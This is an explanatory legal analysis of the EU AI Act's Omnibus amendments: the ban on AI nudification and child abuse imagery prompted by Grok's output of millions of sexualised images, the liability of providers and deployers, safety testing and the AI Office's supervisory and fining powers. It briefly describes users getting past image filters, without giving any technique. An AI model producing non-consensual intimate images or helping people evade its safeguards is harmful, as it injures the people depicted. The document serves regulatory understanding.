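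The 3 million figure is a poor guide to how many images the later ban would have covered, because CCDH counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised (The Daily Aus, *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*) and didn't assess whether the people shown had consented (Particle.news, *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats 23,000 as the minimum number of child sexual abuse images, but that number is an estimate, and a sexualised picture of a child doesn't always meet the legal definition of abuse material.

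Several countries banned Grok. On 14 January, X limited image editing to paying users, blocked the feature where it was illegal and banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The separate Grok app reportedly continued to produce undressed images of people. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. The European Commission investigated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

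In the European Parliament, the ban began as an initiative by individual members, according to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). "Nudifiers", apps that make clothed people in photos appear naked, had been causing scandals for years, but Grok drew far more attention to the problem. Belgium's digital minister, Vanessa Matz, backed what became known as the "Grok amendment", according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Negotiators included the ban in their deal of 7 May.

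Without the ban, the AI Act would have dealt with a fake nude of a real person mainly through the duty to label deepfakes, but a label does little for the person depicted. When the ban took effect, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said that removing such images afterwards or being transparent about them "is not nearly enough".

### What counts as intimate material

The new Article 5(1)(ba) concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate images, videos, audio or similar material. The material must meet four conditions, most of which recital 12 explains in more detail:

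- It is realistic. The person's face, voice or body must be credible, but the setting needn't be, and the body needn't match the person's real one. A convincing nude of a politician on the moon counts.
- It depicts an identifiable natural person. A nude of someone who doesn't exist is outside this ban.
- It shows the person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Intimate parts include the genitals, the anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts.
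- The person has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that generation or manipulation.

The consent must come from the person in the picture, and it must cover what the AI does. A woman who posts a beach photo hasn't agreed to a nude version of it, and posing for an erotic photographer doesn't count as consent to AI-made images. Most of the wording of the consent requirement comes from the definition of consent in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which silence or a pre-ticked box is not enough.

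The third condition leaves out much of what happened on X. A bikini picture usually shows no intimate parts, so the ban would not normally cover an image made by asking for "put her in a bikini". Such a fake can still humiliate a woman at work almost as much as a fake nude. X's own rule against putting real people in revealing clothes is stricter. In recital 14, the European Union defends the ban as a justified limit on freedom of expression partly because it is so narrow, which is a reasonable legal argument.

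### Child sexual abuse material

Article 5(1)(bb) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. The definition of this material comes from Directive 2011/93/EU. It covers depictions of a child in real or simulated sexually explicit conduct, depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes, and live performances of the same kind. It also covers depictions of people who appear to be children and realistic images of children who don't exist.

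The ban therefore applies even if nobody could identify the child, and consent is irrelevant. The one exception is where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that the person had a legitimate reason. Recital 13 gives the examples of authorities that produce such material to investigate crime and testers who check whether a system complies with the ban.

### When a provider or a deployer is liable

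Taken alone, these two points would ban almost every capable image generator, because most could produce such material under some circumstances. Article 5(1a) limits them. A provider may not put a system on the market or into service in either of two situations:

1. Making the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose.
2. Such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

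The second situation extends the ban beyond nudifiers to chatbots and general image generators. The ban doesn't apply to a system merely because it can draw naked bodies or because it once produced a result that nobody can repeat. In early January, Grok would probably have fallen under the ban for its handling of requests to remove clothes, since users got results with a few plain words and X added its main barriers only later.

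Nudifier sites might say that they are meant only for images of people who have consented. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that their main precaution is to ask users to confirm this through checkboxes and pop-up warnings. But recital 12 calls for means of reliably collecting and demonstrating the depicted person's consent, and a box ticked by the uploader does not demonstrate it. Even if an authority accepted the stated purpose, it could still use the second test, because it is easy to foresee that customers will upload photos of other people.

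A deployer violates the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, which includes getting round a filter to do so. A deployer that produces such material by accident doesn't violate the ban, nor does one that uses a badly protected system for lawful work. If an advertising agency uses a generator with no filters to picture a footballer at the supermarket, the generator's provider may be breaking the law, but the agency is not.

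### A photo editor and an open model

Suppose a company runs a photo app that edits pictures according to typed instructions. The app blocks requests to undress people and checks every result for nudity before displaying it. In March 2027, users discover a phrase that gets past both filters every time.

The company has not necessarily broken the law. According to recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. But the company must allow for foreseeable attempts to bypass them and correct misuse that it observes or hears about. It has a good defence if it blocks the phrase within days, but not if it leaves the gap open for months because the feature brings in subscribers.

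Openly released image models, such as Stable Diffusion, are a harder case because their developers can't see how people use downloaded copies or take them back. The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices, so an open licence doesn't exempt a provider from the ban. However, under recital 12, the corrective measures a provider must take depend on how it released the system. The developer of an open model can take most safeguards only before release, such as removing nude pictures from the training data.

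According to Köver, anyone who later retrains the model on pornography is responsible for the modified system. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned lawmakers against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. It argued that this would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it.

The limit on "significant technical modification" addresses much of that concern, but the Omnibus doesn't define the phrase. If a user can disable a filter by deleting one line of code, an authority could reasonably conclude that the modification is trivial and the safeguard was inadequate.

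It is also unclear whether the ban applies to a model on its own. The ban covers AI systems, and according to recital 97 of the original Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. A developer that publishes only the model could argue that the ban applies to whoever builds an app around it. Mantzarlis found at least two nudifier sites that send photos to a model labelled Qwen, the name of an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ban applies to the sites, but Alibaba's responsibility is doubtful.

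### Cartoons, clothes and hospital scans

Recital 12 settles most of the simpler cases. The table covers only material depicting adults. It shows whether an output is prohibited material, but whether the provider or deployer is liable still depends on Article 5(1a).

| Output | Prohibited material? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's virtual try-on app shows a customer in a new jacket | No | It exposes no intimate parts |
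| The same app puts transparent underwear on a photo of somebody else | Yes, without that person's consent | It exposes intimate parts |
| A cartoon of a naked politician | No | It is not realistic |
| A brighter version of an existing nude photo | No | It doesn't increase exposure |
| An existing nude photo with a sexual act added | Yes, without consent | It changes what the person appears to be doing |
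| A fake sex recording in a singer's cloned voice | Yes, without consent | Realistic audio counts |
| A medical image of a patient's breast | No, if the patient consents | Emergency treatment is possible without consent |

Article 5(1b) excludes from the ban edits, such as brightening, that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor alter the sexual activity shown. The ban therefore does not apply if a man uses AI to sharpen a stolen nude photo of his former partner, although sharing the photo may be a crime.

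The exclusion of cartoons applies only to the ban on intimate material. Whether the ban on child abuse material covers drawings of children depends on the definitions in Directive 2011/93/EU and the national law that implements them.

### Safety testing

A provider can only show that its filters work by trying to defeat them. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to testing before a system is on the market, but providers also need to test filters afterwards, as users find new ways around them.

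For child abuse material, testers can rely on recital 13 only if their country's law recognises the defence, so the legal risk of the same test could vary between member states. For intimate images of adults, the Omnibus has no such exception. A tester who asks a system for a nude of a real person who hasn't agreed is using it for the prohibited purpose, whatever the motive. The safe options are to use consenting volunteers or invented faces.

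A test with an invented face doesn't prove a violation, because the picture shows no identifiable person. Mantzarlis tried a photorealistic AI-generated image on ten nudifier sites. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. This strongly suggests that the sites have no effective filter, but a site could claim that it would have stopped a photo of a real person. Mantzarlis therefore suggests letting regulators see exactly how the sites process photos, or creating a legal safe harbour for tests with real pictures that people donate.

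### A private individual at home

A man who runs a photo of his neighbour through a nudifier at home and keeps the result to himself doesn't violate the ban, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The company that provides the nudifier does violate it. If the man made such pictures for paying customers, he would probably be acting professionally and therefore be a deployer.

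Criminal law covers part of the gap. Directive (EU) 2024/1385, on violence against women, requires member states to punish people who make fake images of someone in sexually explicit activities and then publish them without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. They must also punish people who try to coerce someone by threatening to publish such images. Member states have until June 2027 to put these rules into national law.

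The directive doesn't require member states to punish someone who makes a fake intimate picture but never shares it. Its offence of making and publishing fakes also refers only to sexually explicit activities, so whether a fake picture of someone standing naked is a crime may depend on national law. The person depicted may also have a civil claim, since the Omnibus doesn't affect national remedies for privacy, dignity and the right to one's own image.

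The law is much stricter if the picture shows a child. Directive 2011/93/EU criminalises producing or possessing the material even if nobody shares it, though member states may exempt some realistic images that a person makes and keeps solely for private use.

### Are "reasonable and adequate" safeguards too vague?

A provider that misjudges its safeguards risks the highest fine in the AI Act, but the Omnibus doesn't specify how often a filter may fail. Article 5(1a) requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material, while recital 12 also accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The difference matters for a popular service, because a filter that stops 99% of attempts greatly reduces the material but would still let through 10,000 out of a million attempts.

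The recital does give providers something to work with. It lists measures that they could take:

- cleaning the training data
- training the model to refuse
- checking prompts and filtering results
- restricting what users may do
- detecting abuse and acting on reports from the public

A company that offers image editing to millions of people and has done none of this could hardly claim that the law was unclear. The comparison with the state of the art also gives providers a practical reference point. OpenAI and Google, for example, block requests to show a person naked, although users can get round their filters, as Köver notes. If the best available filters sometimes fail, an authority can't reasonably demand that a small company's filters never fail.

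On 2 December, the day the new bans took effect, the Commission published draft guidelines on them, and it is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Companies had had four months since July to adapt their systems, with no draft guidelines to work from.

A precise list of compulsory measures would have been easier to follow, but it would have gone out of date quickly, and the maker of a nudifier app could have installed each item in its weakest form. The vague wording doesn't help the worst offenders, because a system built to undress people without consent is illegal whatever safeguards it has. The uncertainty mostly affects companies with general image tools, especially small ones that can't afford constant testing. Their best protection is probably a record of what they tested, what failed and how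 quickly they fixed it.

### The first days of the ban

Both bans have applied to new and older systems since 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and SMEs face the lower of the two amounts (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudifier site with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000, and an order to withdraw the system would hurt it far more.

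Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the ban's first morning. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Only one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared the unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

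On the ban's first day, some countries had nobody who could start a case. This is a more serious problem than the lack of completed cases, since no authority could have finished one that day. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, The Brussels Times reported with the news agency Belga on 1 December. In October, Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, had already urged member states to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026).

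Belgium intends to give the main role to its telecoms regulator, the Belgian Institute for Postal Services and Telecommunications. Matz, the minister who had backed the Grok amendment, said the country's plan to involve several sector authorities required more legal work. The government has set money aside, but parliament hasn't scheduled a vote on the law. Austria's Green party (Grüne, 2026) said on 2 December that Austria had still not named a competent authority.

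Other countries are further ahead. Germany's enforcer, the Federal Network Agency, has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work, according to Köver. Ireland set up its AI Office about five months before the ban began. Whether a national authority or the Commission's AI Office handles a tool depends mainly on who made the system and its underlying model, and on whether the system is part of a very large platform. The Commission says that individuals and organisations can also enforce the bans directly in court, so a victim in Austria doesn't have to wait for an authority to act.

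The Commission first targeted the companies that help users find nudifiers. On 2 December it sent information requests to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they keep such apps from spreading. It used the DSA because these companies are intermediaries, while the AI Act's ban applies to whoever provides or uses the AI system. Going through intermediaries could work faster than fining the sites, whose operators may be hard to find. Mantzarlis found that the sites rely on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and that the platform behind one site was advertising on Meta.

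### Images already online

Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said that the ban stops the abuse "at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Because it acts at the source, the ban does nothing about pictures that already exist. The Omnibus doesn't require anyone to delete them, and closing down a nudifier doesn't remove the pictures its users have already posted.

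*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Manipulated images were live for eight members, all women. The broader "associated" category includes "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudifier beside a politician's biography or portrait. The researchers found these for 22 members. A gateway page isn't itself an AI system, so the ban can only make it useless by removing the nudifier it links to.

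People who want an existing image removed must rely on other laws, mainly the DSA, the GDPR and national rules on privacy and image rights. Shultz and colleagues point out that none of the EU laws sets a fixed deadline for removal, whereas new rules in the United States and the United Kingdom require it within 48 hours. Victims usually have to find and report the images themselves. The DSA's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, but most of the material is on small sites, often outside the EU.

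Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce those it already has. For Grok, better enforcement might have been enough, because X was already subject to the DSA's duty to assess and reduce serious risks. Enforcement would have done less about a small nudifier site, which has no such duty, so the new ban fills a gap there. Even when authorities shut such sites down, traces remain in search results. Shultz and colleagues found records for 26 members of Parliament that pointed to domains already taken offline. They want search engines to remove all results for a domain automatically once authorities have seized it.

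## Which AI systems the AI Office now supervises

National authorities enforce the AI Act for most AI systems, but the Omnibus makes the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups of systems, which include ChatGPT and Grok. Under Article 3(47), the Act's references to the AI Office mean the European Commission.

The original Act gave the AI Office a smaller and vaguer role. Osborne Clarke's comparison of the two versions shows that the old Article 75(1) let the AI Office supervise a system if its provider had also developed the general-purpose model underneath. However, the article didn't stop national authorities from supervising the same system, so two supervisors could have investigated one chatbot and disagreed. The Omnibus replaced the article before it started to apply, so this never happened. The new division of supervision took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy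 Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

### The two routes to the AI Office

The new Article 75(1) makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for

- (a) systems based on a general-purpose AI model, if the same provider or providers in the same undertaking developed both the model and the system, and
- (b) systems that are, or are integrated into, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

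In EU law, an undertaking is an economic unit, often a corporate group. If the law had kept the old wording, a group could have avoided supervision by the AI Office by having one subsidiary develop the model and another develop the chatbot.

Route (b) applies regardless of who made the system or whether it uses a general-purpose model. The Commission designates services that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

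Four exceptions to route (a) leave systems with national authorities:

- systems related to products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices
- Annex III systems for critical infrastructure, such as AI that keeps a power grid safe
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)"
- Annex III systems for the administration of justice, such as a tool that helps judges research the law

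One exception covers AI systems "related to" products regulated under the laws in Annex I, but the Omnibus doesn't explain how close the relation must be. Annex I includes the radio equipment law, which covers phones, so a phone maker could argue that a national authority should supervise its built-in assistant.

Article 74(6) deals only with financial institutions, so the exception that cites it, read strictly, would never cover a police force or a border authority. Lawmakers presumably meant the condition to apply only to financial institutions.

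That exception also depends on who provides the system. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes it as covering AI "used for law enforcement", but the Act's wording covers AI "provided by" law enforcement authorities. If a company builds a tool for the police on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises the company.

Deployers mostly stay under national supervision. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if that deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. The European Data Protection Supervisor remains responsible for AI that EU institutions use.

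### Who supervises whom

| Case | Supervisor of the provider | Supervisor of the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on its own models | AI Office | AI Office for OpenAI itself, a national authority for business customers |
| Grok inside X | AI Office | AI Office for X, which is in the same group as Grok's developer |
| The software company's hiring tool, built on another firm's model | National authority | National authority for the supermarket |
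| A bank's own credit model | Normally the national financial supervisor | The same, because the bank has both roles |
| A city that uses a large provider's assistant, built on that provider's own model | AI Office | National authority for the city |

ChatGPT now qualifies by both routes. OpenAI develops both the models and the chatbot, and on 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms the same day. Under the AI Act, any AI system built into either service then came under the AI Office's supervision, even if a national authority had previously supervised it.

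Grok also qualifies by both routes when people use it inside X. Vergnolle found that Grok comes in three variants, and the AI Office supervises the separate Grok app too. The app isn't part of X, but it qualifies because xAI makes both the app and the model.

When a software company builds a hiring tool on another developer's language model, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. If the authority can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever the Office considers relevant. If the model's developer bought the software company, the AI Office would take over supervision of the tool, even though the tool hadn't changed.

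The tool could also have two supervisors. Suppose a job site that the Commission has designated as a very large platform builds the tool into its service. The AI Office would supervise the software company for the version on the job site, and a national authority would supervise the company for the version at the supermarket. If the job site is only a deployer, a national authority would still supervise it. This is odd, because recital 32 justifies route (b) by the platforms' reach and influence.

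A bank's typical credit model is a statistical program trained for one task. It isn't built on a general-purpose model, so route (a) doesn't apply. Even if the bank trained its own large language model and built a credit scorer on it, the exception for financial institutions would keep it under the same supervisor. For many larger banks, the national authority should also pass relevant findings to the European Central Bank.

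If the city uses the assistant only to answer residents' questions about opening hours, it is a deployer. If it sets the assistant up to decide who gets housing benefit, Article 25 could make it the provider of a new high-risk system once the high-risk rules apply. A national authority would then probably supervise the city as both provider and deployer, because the city and the model's developer are separate undertakings.

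### How the two levels work together

A national authority that suspects OpenAI of breaking the AI Act with ChatGPT can't open its own case under the Act, but it can ask the AI Office to assess the matter. It sends the request through the single point of contact that each member state must name. The request must identify the company, describe the facts and the rules at issue, and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion.

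Within four months, the AI Office must say whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, explain why. It must take "utmost account" of the request but doesn't have to act on it, and the Omnibus gives the national authority no way to override a refusal. If the AI Office does act, it must report major developments and the outcome to the point of contact.

Four months is a long time for an online service, as the Grok scandal showed. The AI Office can act sooner, and it can also start on its own initiative or after a complaint. But a country that hasn't named a point of contact has no formal channel for making a request.

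Article 75a(2) contains a second version of the same right, which lets an authority send a request when it merely "has reason to suspect" a breach but sets no deadline for an answer. An authority that wants a reply within four months should therefore meet the first version's stricter test.

Normally, the provider of a high-risk AI system reports a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. Under the Omnibus, providers supervised by the AI Office will instead report to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an AI assistant from a company based in Ireland contributes to a death in Portugal, the rule requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but doesn't mention the Portuguese one. The AI Office may still inform Portugal, and probably would.

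The AI Office notifies a country's authority before it restricts, withdraws or recalls a system on that country's market, but the notice doesn't give the authority a veto. The AI Office must also consult other authorities "where appropriate", and they must help when it needs them, for example with an inspection. If an investigation involves access to a city's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must assist.

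The AI Office is also responsible for checking some of the high-risk systems it supervises before they reach the market. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this among the expanded tasks, but few systems will need the check. It applies only where the Act requires an outside conformity assessment. Among Annex III systems, only certain biometric ones require this, and route (a) excludes regulated products. For example, a very large social network would need the check if it added a tool for reading emotions from users' videos without fully applying harmonised standards. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly. If the body does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw the task with immediate effect.

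Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights request information from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the company if necessary. For ChatGPT, the market surveillance authority is the AI Office. It is unclear how the requesting authorities may use the information they receive. Article 77 gives them access so that they can fulfil their own mandates, such as enforcing discrimination law, but Article 75a(8) restricts the use of information that the AI Office has collected with its new powers to "the purpose of this Regulation". They can avoid this problem where other laws let them question the company directly, because the Omnibus does not change those powers.

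### The overlap with the Digital Services Act

The Commission already enforces the DSA's strictest duties for very large platforms and search engines, so under route (b) it supervises both the platform and the AI inside it. According to recital 32, this should make enforcement more coherent.

The recital makes the DSA's risk assessments, risk reduction and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing such AI. The Commission's DSA staff may then ask the AI Office for its opinion, for example on whether one of the AI Act's prohibitions applies. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

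Starting there works only if the company's risk assessment covers the AI. X has published three annual reports under the DSA, and none assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because each variant of it is either part of X's service or a related system. She wants the Commission to make clear that platforms can't leave out integrated services at will.

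A similar question about scope now arises for ChatGPT, which must meet the DSA's extra duties by January 2027. OpenAI reports 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, but much of what people do in ChatGPT involves no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider it unsettled how far the designation reaches beyond search, though they see a case for treating the chat function as a related system that OpenAI must assess. The AI Office supervises the chat function either way, because OpenAI made both the model and the product. But if the DSA assessment leaves out the chat function, the AI Office will have no DSA assessment of it to build on.

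Recital 32 also limits the exchange of evidence. Authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other "only provided the undertaking agrees", which a company under suspicion has little reason to do. Article 75a(8) sets a similar but binding limit on information that the AI Office collects with its new powers, and doesn't mention consent. For information obtained under the other law and used to enforce the AI Act, the Omnibus sets a limit only in the recital.

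If X gives the Commission internal tests of Grok's image filters in the DSA investigation, and the tests suggest that Grok violates the ban on intimate imagery, the AI Office shouldn't use those documents to prove the violation unless X consents. The AI Office can still request the same tests under the AI Act, because the recital doesn't prevent it, so the limit delays the AI Office more than it protects X's secrets.

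A fair reason for the limit is that a company answering questions in one case should know which accusations it faces. Under the recital, authorities should also respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same offence and take earlier fines for the same conduct into account. Still, the consent rule works against the coherence that the recital gives as the reason for a single supervisor.

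### One supervisor or twenty-seven

The case for supervision by the AI Office is strongest for the big chatbots. ChatGPT is much the same product across the EU, and 27 national authorities could reach different conclusions about it. The AI Office already supervises the underlying model, where many of the faults will originate. The Commission estimated that the work would take 53 posts at EU level but 117 if it stayed with the member states, according to a presentation in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025).

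Central supervision also helps people in countries that have been slow to name their own authorities. Austria had still not named one when the ban on intimate imagery took effect, but the AI Office in Brussels supervises Grok and can act if Grok makes a fake nude of an Austrian. The Office has opened an online complaint tool for such cases, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Austrians can't use the tool to complain about a nudifier site built on another firm's model, because such sites fall under the national authority, which Austria has yet to name.

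The AI Office's distance from users is a drawback, though. A local authority knows the language and the local rules, and is more likely to hear from a school or a tenants' association that an assistant is giving harmful answers. If the assistant is ChatGPT, however, the authority can only pass the problem on to the AI Office. A data protection authority can still act under the GDPR, but many harms don't involve personal data.

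The other worry is that politics could influence enforcement. The Commission proposes AI laws, promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade deals, and it now also decides whether to pursue the largest AI companies. Vergnolle notes that the US administration is already pressing it hard to scale back enforcement of the DSA. Pressure on the Commission alone can now affect supervision of the main American chatbots in every member state. A small national authority might be easier to intimidate, but the effects would be more limited if it gave in.

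Member states asked in December 2025 whether the AI Office would be independent enough. The Commission answered that it already enforces competition law and other digital laws without a separate agency. It added that the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority but isn't one, so the independence requirements for those authorities don't apply. The comparison with competition law is reasonable, especially since companies can challenge the AI Office's decisions before the EU's Court of Justice. The second answer is harder to accept because it explains only why the law doesn't require the Commission to be independent, and leaves open whether it should be.

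The difference matters most for AI that states use on people. Suppose a company uses its own general-purpose model to build a tool that helps border guards judge which travellers pose a risk. Article 74(8) requires member states to give supervision of such tools to their data protection authority or an equally independent body. But because a company provides the tool, the exception for border authorities doesn't apply, and the AI Office supervises the company. The independent national authority supervises only the border guards. Parliament and the Council avoided this for courts by exempting the use regardless of who provides the system, and they could have done the same for borders and policing.

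## How the AI Office investigates and fines

Four new articles, 75a to 75d, govern the AI Office's cases about AI systems. They build on *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*, the general market surveillance law under which national authorities check products such as toys and kettles. The Omnibus adds steps that the Commission already uses in competition and Digital Services Act cases, such as preliminary findings and binding commitments.

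An imagined case shows how the procedure works. An American AI company with an annual turnover of €10 billion and an office in Dublin trains its own language model. In March 2028 it launches a tool built on that model to rank job applicants. The AI Office supervises the company because the company made both the model and the tool, and the high-risk rules apply because the launch came after 2 December 2027. That autumn, a rejected applicant in Lisbon notices that the tool ranks the same CV lower when it mentions a year of parental leave.

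### Complaint and information requests

The applicant can complain to the AI Office under Article 85, as can anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act. The AI Office doesn't have to open a case in response, and Articles 75a to 75d give the applicant no say if it closes one. But in cases about general-purpose models, which follow the procedure in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a company that built its product on a model and complained about the model's provider may comment before the Commission closes the case.

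The AI Office may use its powers before it formally opens an investigation, so it would probably begin by asking questions. It can ask them in a simple request or in a decision. The table shows how the two differ for the imagined company.

| | Simple request | Request by decision |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer | No | Yes |
| No answer | No penalty | Fine of up to €300 million, plus daily payments |
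| Incorrect or misleading answer | Fine of up to €100 million | Fine of up to €100 million |
| Incomplete answer | Unclear | Fine of up to €100 million, plus daily payments |
| Review by the EU's Court of Justice | Nothing binding to challenge | Yes |

The unclear entry comes from a mismatch between two articles. Article 75a(3) requires the AI Office to warn recipients of a simple request only about fines for incorrect or misleading answers, but Article 75c(4) also penalises incomplete answers and doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of request. A company that answers only some of the questions should therefore state what it has left out.

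The ceilings also have an odd effect. Refusing to answer a decision can cost three times as much as lying in reply to it.

Because the hiring tool is high-risk, the AI Office can demand the technical documentation and the data the company used to train and test it. It can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance, and only after tests and checks based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. It must send a copy of each request to the authority of the country where the company or its legal representative is based, in this case Ireland.

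### Opening the investigation

The company replies that it tested the tool for bias and found none, but it supplies no results. The AI Office may now open an investigation if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach. It must notify the company, but the Omnibus doesn't require it to tell the public. It only has to publish its decisions under Articles 75b and 75c, which come at the end, so the applicant in Lisbon may not learn of the investigation until it is over.

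An early order to keep data would be sensible. Otherwise, the company could use a routine update to replace the version that ranked the applicant, and the evidence would be lost.

The AI Office can also order the company to give it access to the tool and explain how it works. Its staff could then submit thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the year of parental leave. The Omnibus doesn't specify how much access the company must give, so the company might offer only the ordinary customer version and watch which CVs the testers submit. The rules for models are much more detailed. They mention source code, model weights and the same level of access as the provider's own employees, and they let the Commission make the provider switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests.

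### Inspections and the national judge

If the company still withholds its test results, the AI Office can inspect its premises. Officials may enter offices, examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms and files for as long as the inspection requires. They must inform the Irish authority beforehand. They must also tell the company the purpose of the visit, the possible fines and its right to go to the Court of Justice, but they can wait until they arrive to do this, because EU market surveillance law allows unannounced inspections.

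The power to enter covers only premises in the EU. If a company's engineers work in California and its Dublin office sells subscriptions, officials may find little in Dublin. They can also inspect remotely, which could matter more for software than a visit.

The Omnibus itself doesn't require a warrant, but where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the AI Office must apply for it. The AI Office may also apply as a precaution, for example if it expects the company to refuse entry. The judge must promptly check that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. To do so, the judge may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach, how serious the suspected breach is and how the person concerned was involved.

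The judge cannot question whether the inspection is necessary or demand documents from the AI Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision. The same rules apply to the Commission's inspections in competition cases. They prevent judges in 27 countries from reaching different conclusions about one investigation, but they also make the Irish judge rely largely on the AI Office's own account.

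If the company obstructs the visit, the Irish authority must help the AI Office, with police assistance where appropriate. The AI Office can also ask the authority to carry out the whole inspection itself under Irish law.

### Commitments or a decision

Even if the tests confirm the applicant's suspicion, the AI Office cannot find a breach until it has sent the company its preliminary findings and explained which measures it is considering. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before it demands any changes.

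The company can try to settle by offering commitments. It might promise to retrain the ranking model, test every new version for bias and let an outside auditor check the results. If the AI Office is satisfied, it makes the commitments binding and closes the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, or if the company breaks its commitments or gave incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The AI Office can fine the company for breaking a binding commitment without having to prove the original bias.

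A settlement is quick and can fix the tool for everyone. It helps the applicant less if they want to sue, because it doesn't establish that the company broke the law.

Without a settlement, the AI Office can adopt a non-compliance decision, which orders the company to correct the breach within a reasonable period and can include a fine. The company must then describe what it has done. If the evidence is too weak, the AI Office closes the case with a decision that takes effect immediately.

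These steps could take too long when a system is causing serious harm. The rules for models expressly allow urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before proceedings open. Articles 75a to 75d have no equivalent, but according to recital 33, the AI Office can rely on the general power in market surveillance law to order corrective action, including withdrawing a product. The recital names this power as one that the new articles don't restrict, so a company would have a weak objection if it argued that an order without preliminary findings bypasses Article 75c.

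The published decision must name the company and give the main content and any penalty. The company can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice, whose lower chamber, the General Court, would hear the case first. The Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines and daily payments, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. Under the EU treaties, a decision stays in effect during a challenge unless the Court suspends it.

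### What the company could pay

The AI Office uses the general scale of fines in Article 99. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the scale's percentages always exceed its fixed sums, so only the percentages apply.

| Conduct | Limit | Maximum for this company |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | 7% of annual turnover | €700 million |
| Any other breach of the Act, a disobeyed order or a broken commitment | 3% of annual turnover | €300 million |
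| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | 1% of annual turnover | €100 million |
| Continued refusal to comply | 5% of average daily turnover, per day | About €1.37 million a day |

The hiring company therefore risks a fine of up to €300 million for its biased tool. The amount would depend on factors such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how well the company cooperated.

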